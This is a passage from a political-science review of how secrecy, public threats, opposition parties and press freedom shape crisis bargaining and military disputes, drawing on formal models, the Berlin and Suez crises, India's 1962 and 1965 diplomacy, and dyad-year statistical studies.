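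Secrecy can also serve leaders at the expense of their citizens. In Kurizaki's model, leaders use it to avoid a war that neither side needs, but in Malis (2025), two leaders use diplomatic messages to arrange a provocation. One state attacks first because that helps its security, and the other state's leader welcomes the attack because it weakens a domestic opposition. The leaders can make this bargain through private or public messages. Still, the model suggests that leaders who talk privately are not always trying to keep the peace.

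### What an opposition party can reveal

The models described so far treat each country as a single speaker. In an open political system, foreign governments can also listen to the government's critics. Schultz's claim that opposition parties expose bluffs and confirm real threats is based on a model in which the opposition knows something about how much harm a war would do.

An example with invented probabilities shows how much the opposition's stance could reduce the risk of war. Suppose Belmar thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that Arvia is resolute. That is below the one-third threshold for giving way, so Belmar resists, and war follows 25 per cent of the time. Now suppose Arvia's opposition supports the government 80 per cent of the time when the government is resolute, but only 40 per cent of the time when it is bluffing. After hearing support, Belmar should raise its estimate to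 40 per cent and give way. After hearing dissent, it should lower its estimate to 10 per cent and resist. War now happens only when the government is resolute and the opposition dissents, which is 5 per cent of the time.

This calculation assumes that Belmar's leaders can back down without being punished at home. But an opposition party has to speak in public to be heard, and the more attention the dispute gets, the harder it may be for Belmar's leaders to back down. If backing down in public lowers their payoff by 30, Belmar will fight even when Arvia's opposition has convinced it that the threat is real.

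These models must also explain why anyone should believe the opposition. *Politics at the Water's Edge* (Ramsay 2004) points out that an opposition party has no troops to mobilise or alliances to sign, and faces no direct penalty for its speeches. Schultz assumed that the opposition could send a costly signal, but did not explain within the model what made it costly. Ramsay tried to derive the opposition's credibility from open political competition itself.

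His model has four players: a foreign rival, an incumbent leader, an opposition party and a representative voter. The incumbent and the opposition know how well each of them would manage a war, but the rival and the voter do not. The opposition first endorses the incumbent or declines to. The rival then offers a division of the disputed prize, and war follows if the incumbent rejects it. Finally, the voter chooses between the incumbent and the opposition.

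If only the voter hears the opposition, it will criticise every incumbent, good or bad, because it wants to win office, and the voter will learn nothing. If only the foreign rival hears, the opposition will praise every incumbent to get the best deal for its country, and the rival will learn nothing. When both are listening, an endorsement brings a better offer from the rival but helps the incumbent win re-election, while criticism helps the opposition at the polls but brings a worse offer. Under some conditions, the opposition's best strategy is then to endorse capable incumbents and criticise the rest, so both audiences can learn from what it says.

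In one of Ramsay's numerical examples, the home country has a 20 per cent chance of winning a war, and the opposition cares equally about the prize and about winning office. The opposition endorses only the most capable 18 per cent of incumbents. The rival offers an endorsed incumbent about 33 per cent of the prize and an unendorsed one about 18 per cent. An endorsed incumbent has an 84 per cent chance of re-election, compared with 5 per cent without the endorsement. The rival responds to the endorsement because the opposition gives up much of its chance of winning office by making it.

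This works only if the opposition has mixed motives. If it cares only about office, or only about the national interest, it sends the same message about everybody. Ramsay partly agrees with critics such as Quincy Wright, who thought public argument weakened democracies, because open criticism brings a worse offer than silence. But in the model even a criticised democratic government gets more than an otherwise identical government without elections, because leaders who have to impress voters bargain harder.

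Real politicians have acted as if opposition statements mattered. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, President Truman's Republican opponent, Thomas Dewey, had to decide during the election campaign whether to support Truman's policy. The administration repeatedly sent the under-secretary of state to Dewey's advisers to secure Dewey's endorsement.

Ramsay's main example is the Suez crisis of 1956, when Nasser nationalised the company that ran the canal. Most people in Britain thought the seizure illegal but disagreed about what to do. By the end of August, support for force had largely disappeared outside the governing Conservative Party. The Labour leader, Hugh Gaitskell, and his colleagues attacked Prime Minister Anthony Eden's handling of the crisis, partly from conviction and partly because they saw a chance to bring down the government. Cairo Radio broadcast their speeches,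 and Egypt's delegates at the United Nations quoted Gaitskell to support their case. The US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, also cited the division in Parliament to justify opposing Britain.

Nasser became more relaxed and less willing to compromise as British dissent grew, and by April 1957 he had almost everything he wanted. Ramsay thinks Labour's dissent almost certainly changed what Egypt and the United States could do, though he does not say that Labour alone caused Britain's defeat.

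The case supports his model on who got the better settlement, but it gives less support to the idea that open debate prevents war. In September 1956 Dean Acheson, a former US secretary of state, said that Nasser could no longer regard force as a practical possibility after Labour and the US government had come out against it. Britain and France invaded that autumn anyway. Labour's dissent was better evidence about whether Britain could sustain a war than about whether it would start one. Anyone who took it to mean that Eden would not fight made much the same mistake that Saddam Hussein later made about American opinion. Gaitskell himself complained that the Americans had underestimated how firmly the British felt.

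### When voters can judge the circumstances

Domestic debate reveals facts about the situation as well as about the leader. Legislators may show publicly that the army is ready, that allies will help or that the enemy is weak. Such facts would seem to reduce the danger of war, because they leave each side with less to guess about.

*Circumstances, Domestic Audiences, and Reputational Incentives in International Crisis Bargaining* (Debs and Weiss, 2016) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a country's resolve depends partly on the qualities of its government and partly on external circumstances. At first, neither the voters nor the foreign country can observe either. If domestic debate then reveals that circumstances favour force, the government can obtain better terms than if debate reveals that they don't. So far this resembles the opposition models, but the voters have also learned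 about the circumstances, so they can draw firmer conclusions about the leader from the leader's actions.

Suppose half of all leaders are firm and half are weak. Weak leaders always give way, while firm leaders give way only when circumstances are bad, which is half the time. If voters cannot observe the circumstances, they should put the chance that a leader who gave way is firm at one third, because circumstances may have been bad. If they know that circumstances were good, they should put it at zero. Transparency therefore gives a weak leader in good circumstances a stronger motive to imitate a firm one, because the leader can no longer excuse giving way by saying that the army wasn't ready.

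Debs and Weiss find that this pressure makes peace less likely when debate removes uncertainty about the circumstances. Unlike Fearon's voters, the voters in their model punish leaders for choosing an inappropriate policy, whether or not anyone has made an empty threat. Leaders therefore cannot escape the pressure by keeping their threats private. If the public knows that the country could have fought and won, a leader who never threatened anyone can still look weak for not fighting.

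Theorists disagree about public debate partly because they study its effects on different audiences. Ramsay examines what the rival learns from an opposition that has something to lose by lying, while Debs and Weiss examine what voters learn about their own leader and how a leader who expects their judgement will behave. A single parliamentary debate could both give the rival a more accurate idea of the government's strength and leave the government less free to be moderate.

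### Hidden hostility and hidden violations

Openness may be more helpful to a state that wants to reassure a rival than to one that wants to threaten it. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, point out that a government planning to exploit another state has to discuss the plan with many people, so other states may find out and punish it. To keep the plan secret, the government has to monitor its own officials and limit what they tell each other, which can make the policy much worse. Friendly words can therefore be informative, because a hostile government needs these measures to keep up the pretence and a friendly one doesn't. In a transparent system, where hiding internal communications is hard, the absence of hostile signs is good evidence of peaceful intentions. Suppose Belmar thinks there is an even chance that Arvia is secretly hostile, and that half of all hostile plans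 leak within a month. After a month without a leak, Belmar should lower the chance to one third, and after a second month to one fifth. If only one plan in ten leaked, a quiet month would lower the chance only to about 47 per cent. Yoder and Spaniel illustrate the argument with Germany's attempts at reassurance in July 1914. The argument is harder to apply in a crisis, however, because there may be only a few days in which a leak could appear.

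Exposure can also weaken a rule that most states are keeping. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, describe two ways in which news of one violation can lead to more. Other states may feel threatened and break the rule in self-defence, or they may conclude that violations are common and that breaking the rule will do their reputation little harm. In their model, a well-informed state that wants to uphold the rule stays silent about a violation if exposure would not make the violator stop and other states would be likely to copy it. Otherwise it publicises the violation. Carnegie and Carson compared this prediction with US policy towards 13 nuclear programmes and found that the United States had hidden what it knew about five, including Israel's. American officials thought in 1969 that they could not make Israel give up its weapons, and that open knowledge of them would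 encourage Arab states to seek their own or ask for Soviet protection. Henry Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". The argument applies mainly where states would have kept the rule without further reassurance. Secrecy also has a drawback, since a state that knows enforcers sometimes hide violations may suspect that there are others it hasn't heard about.

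### Assumptions that decide which way transparency cuts

Most of the models of public threats depend on voters punishing a leader who backs down, and theorists have had difficulty explaining why they would. Schultz observes that bluffing can be sensible, as any poker player knows, so it isn't obvious why voters should resent it. Fearon's answer was that citizens care about national honour. Alastair Smith suggested that they take a retreat as a sign of incompetence, but Schultz doubts that a leader who threatens and retreats should look less competent than one who never threatened at all. In a model by Alexandra Guisinger and Smith, which Ramsay describes, voters remove a leader caught bluffing because the country benefits when its leader has a reputation for honesty. This works only if foreign governments attach the reputation to the leader. If they attach it to the country, a new leader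 inherits the bad reputation and voters gain nothing by replacing the old one.

Citizens might also do better to reward a retreat. In *Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost*, their best policy depends on the cost of war. When the cost is low, leaders are too ready to fight, and citizens do best to reward backing down more than fighting. When it is very high, citizens do best to punish backing down, because this strengthens their leader's bargaining position and, in the model, guarantees peace. This result depends on the foreign state being able to back down. With the values in the customs-post example, the same policy would lead to war if Belmar also punished retreat.

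Each side's prior beliefs also matter. Özyurt changed Fearon's model by assuming that some leaders will never back down, for reasons unrelated to the value of the prize or the cost of war. For example, a leader might be certain that domestic politicians would refuse to ratify a retreat. Other leaders can try to pose as this type by holding out. Under these assumptions, a strong domestic audience can become a disadvantage.

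In the earlier case, the audience cost grows by 3 a day in Arvia and 1 a day in Belmar, the prize is worth 10, and war is worth −20. Because Arvia's audience cost grows quickly, a flexible Arvia will hold out only if Belmar seems fairly likely to quit soon. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, Belmar therefore quits at a faster rate than Arvia. This makes each day that Belmar holds out stronger evidence that it will never quit, so Belmar builds a reputation for resolve more quickly than Arvia does.

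Whether this outweighs Arvia's ability to tie its own hands depends on the starting beliefs. If each side sees a one-in-ten chance that the other will never back down, Özyurt's equations imply that Belmar gives way at the outset 70 per cent of the time and Arvia never does. If each side puts the chance at one half, Arvia gives way at the outset a third of the time and Belmar never does. With these values, the advantage passes from Arvia to Belmar when the chance is one third. A free press that makes backing down more damaging may therefore help a government against a rival with a reputation for giving in, but weaken it against one known for stubbornness.

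Fearon's argument is also little help in predicting how many crises there will be. Larger audience costs might discourage a government from starting a dispute, because it would find it harder to get out, or encourage it, because its rivals would be more likely to back down. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018), fitted a model with both effects to monthly dispute records from 1993 to 2007. They treated each pair of countries as two cases, one for each possible initiator. In 81 per cent of these cases, increasing the initiator's audience costs encouraged it to start disputes. So public threats could increase the total number of wars by producing more crises, even if they make each crisis easier to settle.

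The simplest models also assume that publicity is a property of the political system, but Wu (2017), in *Bargaining in Public*, argues that leaders adjust it to suit their purposes. In 1970 the Nixon administration discovered that the Soviet Union was building a submarine base at Cienfuegos in Cuba. Some details reached the press, but Nixon did not want a public confrontation. Officials had orders not to confirm the story to reporters, and the two governments reached an agreement. In 2012 President Obama instead warned Syria publicly that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line". After Syria used them, he called off a planned strike and sought authorisation from Congress, which had little interest in giving it. Wu takes the mild domestic reaction as a sign that citizens care about the policy itself as well as their leader's consistency.

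In Wu's model, moderately accountable leaders make threats more public to show that their citizens are willing to fight, while highly accountable leaders make them less public for the same purpose. A free press limits this choice because editors may publish a threat that ministers wanted to keep quiet. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, also treat audience costs as dependent on how information reaches the public. The target's press matters most for Kurizaki's argument, because a private threat loses its advantage once reporters in the target country find out that their government has given way.

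Finally, the rival has to notice the signal and treat it as meaningful. Ramsay proves that his model always has a second solution, in which the opposition speaks at random and everyone ignores it. He gives a technical reason for setting this solution aside when the conditions for an informative one hold. But a foreign ministry that doesn't follow another country's parliament, or regards everything said there as theatre, would also ignore the opposition and learn nothing even from an honest debate.

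## Archive evidence on how leaders read each other's statements

Researchers who model crisis bargaining usually assume that a government notices its rival's threats and knows what they mean. Declassified files can be used to check this assumption because they record what one government said and how the other interpreted it. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min 2018) uses more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63 to compare how public statements, private statements and military actions affected the White House.

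They argue first that leaders have little attention to spare. The US National Security Council met 172 times between 1958 and November 1963, but explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin only 13 times. Officials this busy will notice a blocked convoy but may miss one speech among hundreds. A public speech also addresses several audiences, including the speaker's own citizens and allies, and the rival hears what is said to all of them, whereas a private message can be written for one reader.

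Katagiri and Min drew three hypotheses from this:

- Actions affect a government's view of its rival's resolve more than public or private statements do.
- Public statements vary more than private ones, and so are noisier.
- Private statements affect the government's view more than public ones do.

The audience-cost model suggests a different order, with public threats at the top and private ones at the bottom.

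### Scoring the Berlin files

After the Second World War the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied part of Berlin, which lay more than 100 miles inside what became East Germany. In November 1958 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly threatened to give East Germany control of the three Western powers' access routes to the city unless they withdrew within six months. He let that deadline pass but issued a second ultimatum in June 1961. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August, and in October American and Soviet tanks faced each other 100 yards apart.

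Katagiri and Min measured private statements with 3,977 State Department documents, mostly telegrams from American diplomats in Bonn, Moscow and Berlin. They measured public statements with 10,715 items from the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a CIA unit that translated foreign broadcasts and press releases. They used another 3,726 documents, from the White House, to gauge what American leaders and their advisers thought about Soviet resolve. To measure actions, they searched *New York Times* coverage of Berlin and found 91 hostile military events. In 81 of these, Soviet or East German forces stopped or detained convoys and other military transports.

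Katagiri and Min split the documents into passages of about 300 words and classified 1,909 of them by hand, by whether they expressed Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin or, in the White House files, concern about that willingness. They trained a statistical model to predict these classifications from the words in each passage, and used it to give every passage a score between 0 and 1. An East German report about a visiting delegation from Guinea scored 0.07. A confidential Soviet complaint that American soldiers had thrown stones and bottles at East German border guards scored 0.89. They counted the passages scoring above 0.5 in each week and checked whether White House concern rose in the weeks when Soviet threats or hostile actions did. Because the White House was unlikely to weigh every radio commentary, they also ran the analysis using only statements by senior figures, such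 as members of the Politburo.

### What moved the White House

Katagiri and Min measured noise by the variance (spread) of the scores. By this measure, public statements were noisier than private ones. Among senior figures, the variance was 0.029 for public statements and 0.019 for private ones. The gap was slightly larger in the most dangerous months, June to November 1961, at 0.031 versus 0.018.

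To estimate the effects on White House beliefs, they used a model that predicts each week's count of White House documents expressing worry from the counts in the previous seven weeks and that week's new signals. The average was about 2.5 documents a week. The table gives the estimated effect of one additional signal, and the only statements included are those by senior figures. The ranges show the results with and without controls for American elections, other US–Soviet disputes and the change of president.

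| One additional signal | Change in the same week | Long-run change |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | +4.5 to 5.8% | +11.6 to 14.9% |
| Private threat | +2.1 to 3.3% | +5.4 to 8.4% |
| Public threat | +0.7 to 1.1% | +1.8 to 2.8% |

All of these effects are small. Even at the top of the range, it took about five private threats to produce one more document expressing worry. The estimates for public threats were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and they were slightly negative when Katagiri and Min counted statements by everyone.

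The order in the table matches the hypotheses, but the evidence for that order is weaker than it looks in the table. Without controls, the gap between the private and public estimates is only about 1.3 times its standard error, if the two are treated as independent. The gap between actions and private threats is about the same size, and chance could easily produce gaps like these. Both gaps are a little over two standard errors when all statements are included, but they shrink again when the controls are added.

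The estimated effect of actions also depends on which events are included. When Katagiri and Min replaced their list with an older dataset of 113 events, the estimated effect of an action fell below that of a private threat by a senior figure. Private statements still had a larger estimated effect than public ones.

Measurement error may explain part of that advantage. The scoring model sorted passages as threatening or not threatening. For public broadcasts, it correctly sorted 88 per cent of one class but only 50 per cent of the other, compared with 83 and 72 per cent for State Department telegrams. Random errors usually shrink an estimated effect, so they would have shrunk the estimated effect of public statements more. Some of the scores are also odd. One White House passage that scored 0.94 lists America's own military options, including nuclear attacks, and contains little about what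 the Soviet Union was willing to do.

### Noise from a controlled press

The Berlin results support the pessimistic case on noise. Washington received many public statements from the Soviet bloc, which varied more than the private ones and had little measurable effect on what the White House wrote. But variance is an imperfect measure of noise. An ambassador who repeated the same threat every week would produce no variance, yet would tell Washington nothing new after the first week. American diplomats also chose what to report home, while the broadcast service collected everything from ultimatums to airport receptions. The private record may therefore be clearer partly because diplomats had filtered it.

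The noise came from broadcasts by the Soviet Union and East Germany, where the state controlled the media, and not from a free press. A dictatorship can evidently produce plenty of noise by addressing many audiences at length. A free press might add to it by reporting critics and unauthorised views, as newspapers did during the Fashoda crisis, but the Berlin files contain no comparison with an open state. They also do not show how Soviet leaders read American newspapers, although Soviet broadcasters did follow them. In March 1959 a Moscow radio commentary used American generals' testimony to the Senate, and a column by the journalist Walter Lippmann, to argue that the Pentagon was ready to start a nuclear war over an "idiotic issue". The commentary shows how open debate can supply a rival with material for propaganda, but it does not show what Khrushchev believed.

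The study also covers only one crisis, and it estimates the effect of an average statement, which may not apply to an unusually clear one. Khrushchev's first ultimatum was public, and nobody in Washington missed it. Katagiri and Min accept that an unmistakable public threat can have more effect than a private one, but think such cases are rare. The study also measures how often White House documents expressed concern, and a worried government may still be wrong about what its rival intends.

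Min applied the findings to North Korea in a summary for the Midwest Political Science Association. He thought President Trump's hostile tweets in 2017 had raised the risk of unintended consequences. But he thought fears that they would commit the United States to war were overblown, partly because other officials were making more measured statements at the same time. If he is right, noise sometimes makes a crisis safer by weakening a reckless threat.

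### The nuclear alert of October 1973

Katagiri and Min's main historical illustration comes from the end of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. In their account, Kissinger agreed on a ceasefire in Moscow, but Israel soon broke it and began to encircle the Egyptian army. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, publicly declared that his country would impose the ceasefire alone if the United States would not help. Late on 24 October, the Nixon administration raised the alert level of all American military commands to DEFCON 3 to show resolve, and the alert was widely reported the next day.

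Each side misread the other. Brezhnev did not intend to join the fighting and had expected Washington to see past his fierce language. The American alert puzzled Soviet leaders. Many concluded that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from Watergate, while others did not realise how serious a DEFCON 3 alert was. Katagiri and Min think the Politburo would probably have mobilised more forces if Brezhnev had not opposed it, and they credit private messages with ending the standoff.

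The Watergate theory resembles Nasser's reading of the Israeli press in 1967. American politics was so visible that Soviet leaders could easily find a domestic explanation for a military warning.

The episode fits the rest of Katagiri and Min's argument less well. Actions are supposed to be the most effective kind of signal, but the alert got Moscow's attention without making clear what Washington meant. Brezhnev also made his threat to act alone in a letter to Nixon, which the Soviet ambassador delivered privately, so a private message helped cause the alarm that later private messages calmed.

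### Threats that leaders keep vague

Audience costs can help a leader only if the leader makes a clear public commitment and the rival understands why it would be hard to abandon. The historian Marc Trachtenberg looked for both conditions in a 2012 article on about a dozen crises. According to the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, he chose crises "involving great powers, at least one of which was a democracy", that ended without war. He found little sign that audience costs mattered. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev, who wrote a reply, summarises Trachtenberg as claiming that democratic leaders avoid commitments that could create audience costs, that their opponents ignore the commitments they do make, and that other factors explain the outcomes better.

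Slantchev objects that part of this criticism is misdirected, because the theory does not specify which kinds of government can generate audience costs. This is a fair defence of the model, but Fearon did suggest that democracies had an advantage, and that suggestion is a large part of why the theory became popular. A more serious limitation is that Trachtenberg left out crises that ended in war, so his cases cannot test Fearon's warning that two leaders may both commit themselves so firmly that neither can retreat.

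*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) reached a similar conclusion from crises after 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis. Snyder and Borghard argue that leaders rarely make threats that would bind them, because at the start of a crisis they don't know how far the other side will go. A vague threat lets a leader test the rival's reaction without being forced to fight. Snyder and Borghard cite Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's earlier study of twentieth-century crises, which found no case of a threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Leaders spoke of "grave consequences" more often than they named a military response. They could later back down by saying that the rival's action was not quite what they had warned against, or that they would respond in another way.

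Snyder and Borghard also doubt that voters care much about consistency for its own sake. They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs had a secondary influence in a few cases, but only where the public had wanted a hard line before the leader made any threat. They add that threatened authoritarian governments do not reason about democratic politics in the way the theory requires.

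Defenders of the theory respond to both historical studies by arguing that leaders who expect to be punished for bluffing will avoid it, so historians will seldom see the punishment even if it has a strong influence. Vague threats might then be evidence that leaders fear audience costs. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders avoid empty threats mainly because such threats are bad policy. Cautious wording is consistent with both explanations, so private records of why leaders chose it would be better evidence.

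In a statistical study, *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found that a country's audience costs depend partly on whether its press is free. They also estimate that larger audience costs would make the world more peaceful overall, because they discourage a country's potential opponents from starting disputes, even though they encourage the country itself to start them. However, these estimates come from a model that assumes audience costs influence leaders, so they cannot show that leaders actually think this way.

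If Snyder and Borghard are right, openness may still expose leaders in a crisis to the pressure from voters that Debs and Weiss describe, without the supposed advantage of making their threats more believable.

### Messages garbled before they leave

The Berlin study attributes noise mainly to too many statements for too many audiences. In *Lost in Transmission* (2025), Casler and Jost look for its source inside the government that sends the message. They borrow from information theory, in which a sender puts a meaning into a signal and transmits it, and a receiver detects and interprets it. Leaders usually leave composing and transmitting the signal to diplomats, ministers and soldiers, who can change the message before the other government receives it.

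Sometimes officials don't know what the leader wants. The US ambassador to Iraq, April Glaspie, met Saddam Hussein in July 1990 without specific instructions, so she repeated the standing American position that countries should settle border disputes by negotiation. At other times officials know what the leader wants but disagree. When Nixon ordered a nuclear alert in 1969 to pressure the Soviet Union over Vietnam, his defence secretary thought it unwise and deliberately delayed part of it.

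Casler and Jost argue that governments can reduce both problems by having leaders, diplomats and military chiefs meet regularly, with staff to pass on instructions and check that officials follow them. They call such arrangements "open", meaning open within the government, so a dictatorship with a well-run cabinet committee can be more open in this sense than a democracy with a free press. Outsiders cannot easily tell which governments have this openness. During the Cuban missile crisis, each superpower assumed that the other's top leaders had approved every signal it received. Governments also tend to interpret contradictory messages as deceit when the cause may be confusion.

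Their main evidence is a comparison of India's diplomacy before and after it reformed its institutions. In 1962 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru was also his own foreign minister, and separate committees dealt with diplomacy and defence. In June, as Indian and Chinese troops closed in on each other along their disputed border, Nehru told a press conference and the Chinese ambassador that talks could begin without a Chinese withdrawal. But none of the notes his foreign ministry delivered to the Chinese embassy that month mentioned his interest in talks.

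India's defence minister, V. K. Krishna Menon, met China's foreign minister in Geneva in late July. The Chinese delegation proposed a joint statement promising further talks. Menon had no instructions and cabled Nehru, who approved, but the Chinese had left by the time his answer arrived. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, apparently took the unsigned statement as a sign that India did not want to talk. Indian troops had also attacked Chinese positions the day before the meetings began, which made India's interest in talks look insincere. China issued orders for war in early October. Arthur Lall, an Indian diplomat at Geneva, later wrote that another round of talks might have averted the war.

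The episode complicates the Berlin finding that private statements are clearer than public ones. In June 1962 Nehru's public remarks expressed his position accurately, while the confidential notes left out the most important part. Publicity did harm later, when Nehru publicly denied that Menon had negotiated with the Chinese, and Chinese officials took his denial as a rejection of talks. After China turned down a further Indian approach in August, criticism at home helped push Nehru to give up his flexible position.

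India handled its next crisis differently. After the 1962 war, Nehru created a committee that brought diplomatic and military leaders together, and his successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, appointed a separate foreign minister. The committee met almost daily during the 1965 war with Pakistan. After the ceasefire, Indian officials consistently told foreign governments that Shastri wanted peace and would discuss withdrawing troops, but would not bargain over Kashmir. Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, had dismissed a summit as unproductive. By 31 December he had read Shastri's position correctly, telling his cabinet that India might withdraw its forces but would not yield on Kashmir. The two leaders reached an agreement at Tashkent in January 1966.

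India was a democracy in both crises, so its political system cannot explain the change. Casler and Jost also reject the idea that India had more diplomats in 1965, since its foreign ministry had shrunk from 2,875 staff to 2,285. The effect of the fighting itself is harder to rule out. In 1962 India and China were still heading towards war, while by the end of 1965 India and Pakistan had fought one and were under pressure from the superpowers to settle. Casler and Jost reply that clashes continued after the ceasefire and that Ayub at first distrusted India. Even so, each side learns a good deal about the other during a war, and Ayub might have become more realistic even if India's messages had been less consistent. Two crises with different opponents are not enough to separate these causes.

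Casler and Jost's shorter examples make a better case that noise can arise without free media. In 1969, during China's border conflict with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister, Lin Biao, ordered the country's nuclear forces to mobilise because paperwork between him and Mao Zedong had gone astray and he misunderstood what Mao wanted. In 2010, China's foreign ministry and military issued contradictory statements about the sinking of a South Korean warship because the leadership had given them unclear guidance.

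## Statistical studies of press freedom and military disputes

Case studies mostly examine disputes that became serious, so they miss any that openness prevented. Statistical studies can account for these by covering many countries in quiet years as well as dangerous ones. Most find that countries with free media have had fewer military disputes with each other, which supports the view that openness helps keep the peace. Fewer studies have examined how openness affects a dispute that has already begun, and their results are mixed.

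### How researchers count disputes

The data for these studies resemble a spreadsheet with one row for each pair of countries in each year. One column records whether the pair had a militarized dispute that year, meaning that one state threatened, displayed or used force against the other. Other columns record each country's press freedom, system of government and army strength, and whether the two shared a border. Researchers usually analyse the rows with logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no event changes with one factor while the others stay the same. Steve Miller, in *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets*, describes such models as the most common way to explore the causes of conflict between states.

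About 180 countries form roughly 16,000 pairs, which would fill more than 350,000 rows of data over twenty-two years, with one row per pair per year. Researchers often keep only neighbours, or other pairs with a realistic chance of fighting, because countries such as Paraguay and Mongolia would probably stay at peace whether or not their media were free.

Some studies examine how often disputes start, which researchers call onset. They use every observation in the dataset, including the many with no dispute. Others examine escalation, which is what happens after a dispute starts. These studies include only disputes and measure outcomes such as whether the target responded with force or whether anyone died.

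The model in Schultz's 1999 article shows that openness could affect onset and escalation differently. If openness works by letting rivals see what a government wants, threats, resistance to threats, and wars should all become rarer. But if it works by raising audience costs, the government should make more threats and meet less resistance, and wars could become more or less common. Schultz complained that scholars had tested the democratic peace using the chance of a crisis, the chance of a war, and the chance that a crisis becomes a war, with little recognition that these are different things.

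A militarized dispute is also a much looser category than an international crisis. Gibler and Little, in *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816-2001*, point out that the standard dataset mixes military actions by one state against another with actions by a state against another country's private citizens, such as the crew of a fishing boat. The second kind is included because the citizens' government protests. Gibler and Little find that the two kinds have different causes, and that mixing them biases most analyses of conflict. Some researchers therefore count only disputes in which somebody died, though Gibler and Little warn in their subtitle that this doesn't fix everything.

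### Free media and the start of disputes

Van Belle (1997), in *Press Freedom and the Democratic Peace*, proposed a reason why two countries with free presses might avoid fighting. In this account, a democratic leader who confronts a dictatorship can dominate the news at home, because journalists give little weight to statements from a government that censors its press. The leader may even become more popular. If the rival also has a free press, journalists treat its officials and newspapers as legitimate sources, so the leader has to share news coverage with the other side and has less to gain from a confrontation.

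Later researchers tested whether free media affected military disputes separately from democracy in general. Choi and James (2007), in *Media Openness, Democracy and Militarized Interstate Disputes*, examined pairs of states from 1950 to 1992. They found that media openness had a "strong dampening effect" on disputes overall and on fatal ones. The effect remained statistically significant when they controlled for democratic institutions, economic ties and shared membership of international organisations. A doctoral dissertation, *Games of information*, covered about 180 countries from 1980 to 2001, using 50,278 observations of one pair of countries in one year. Pairs in which both countries had free media were the least likely to have disputes.

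The most recent test comes from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which compiles measures of democracy. In *Media Freedom, Democracy, and Security*, Nord, Lundstedt and Lindberg (2024) scored each country on censorship, harassment of journalists, self-censorship, bias against opposition parties, criticism of the government and the range of political views in major outlets. They combined the scores into an index and used it to rerun an earlier study by Hegre and colleagues, which covered 173 countries from 1900 to 2010. They looked at the risk that a dispute in which at least one person died would start between two countries. This risk was much lower when both countries had freer media than when either had a low score. The effect was about as large as that of horizontal constraints, the checks that other state institutions place on a government.

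Nord and colleagues conclude that the evidence is strong, but they also say that few researchers have studied media freedom directly and that the findings are less robust than those about democracy. The more cautious judgement seems closer to the truth. The representative on freedom of the media at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe commissioned their report, which may help explain its confident conclusions. Hegre and colleagues had also found that a vigorous civil society was the strongest and most consistent explanation for peace between democracies. Countries with such a civil society tend to have free media as well, so either one might explain the peace.

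These studies mostly measure what a country's own citizens can read. *What you don't know can hurt you* (2013) instead measures how much access foreign media had to each state between 1982 and 1999, which is a better guide to what a rival could learn. States that gave foreign media more access were less likely to start conflicts and less likely to respond to trouble at home with diversionary force, which is force used abroad to distract the public. Part of the reasoning is that rivals who can see that a leader is in political trouble take care not to provide a pretext. In October 1973, however, Soviet leaders who knew about Watergate misread an American nuclear alert as an attempt to distract the public from it.

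### What else free-press countries have in common

These researchers could not assign press freedom to some countries and censorship to others, so they had to separate press freedom statistically from everything that usually accompanies it. Democracy is the hardest to separate. Nord and colleagues report a correlation of 0.9 between media freedom and democracy, where 1 would mean that either could be predicted exactly from the other. Only about a fifth of the variation in media freedom is therefore independent of democracy. In an ordinary regression containing both, the estimate for media freedom would have a margin of error about 2.3 times as wide as if the two were unrelated.

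Schultz cites an earlier comparison in which a measure of press freedom and a standard measure of democracy overlapped 86 per cent of the time. He warned that estimating both effects at once depends heavily on a small number of unusual cases. A few censored democracies, or a few dictatorships with relatively free newspapers, could therefore decide the result. Choi and James's finding that media openness matters even after controlling for democracy is encouraging, but it too depends on a few such cases.

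The way researchers measure democracy can also change their results. *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* reran an influential 1992 study by Stuart Bremer with newer data. Bremer had found that democracies were more peaceful in general, not only towards each other. That finding did not hold under some other measures of democracy. Researchers who control for democracy to isolate the effect of the press have to choose one of these measures.

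Wealth and alliances also make it hard to isolate the effect of press freedom. During the Cold War, most rich countries with free newspapers traded heavily with each other, and many were allies of the United States. They feared the Soviet Union far more than one another, and would have had good reason not to fight each other even without a free press. Choi and James's sample falls almost entirely within those years. *Games of information* extends a decade past the fall of the Berlin Wall, but many of the same alliances and trading ties survived.

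Peace may also produce press freedom. Governments often censor the news when they expect a war, and those with friendly neighbours have one less excuse to do so. Comparing pairs of countries year by year doesn't rule this out if tension builds for several years before the first recorded dispute.

Dispute datasets probably undercount clashes between countries without free media. Researchers code disputes from published reports, and countries with free media produce more of these reports. A shooting on a border between two closed states may never be recorded. If so, free-press countries seem more prone to disputes, relative to other countries, than they are, and studies that find they have fewer disputes may underestimate the difference.

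The association between free media and fewer disputes is probably real, since it appears in several datasets with different measures. It is unknown how much of the association the media cause.

### Whether the target resists

Schultz asked whether target states resist democracies more often, because they suspect a bluff, or less often, because open politics makes bluffs rarer. He examined 1,654 disputes from 1816 to 1980 and counted a target as resisting if it threatened, displayed or used force in response.

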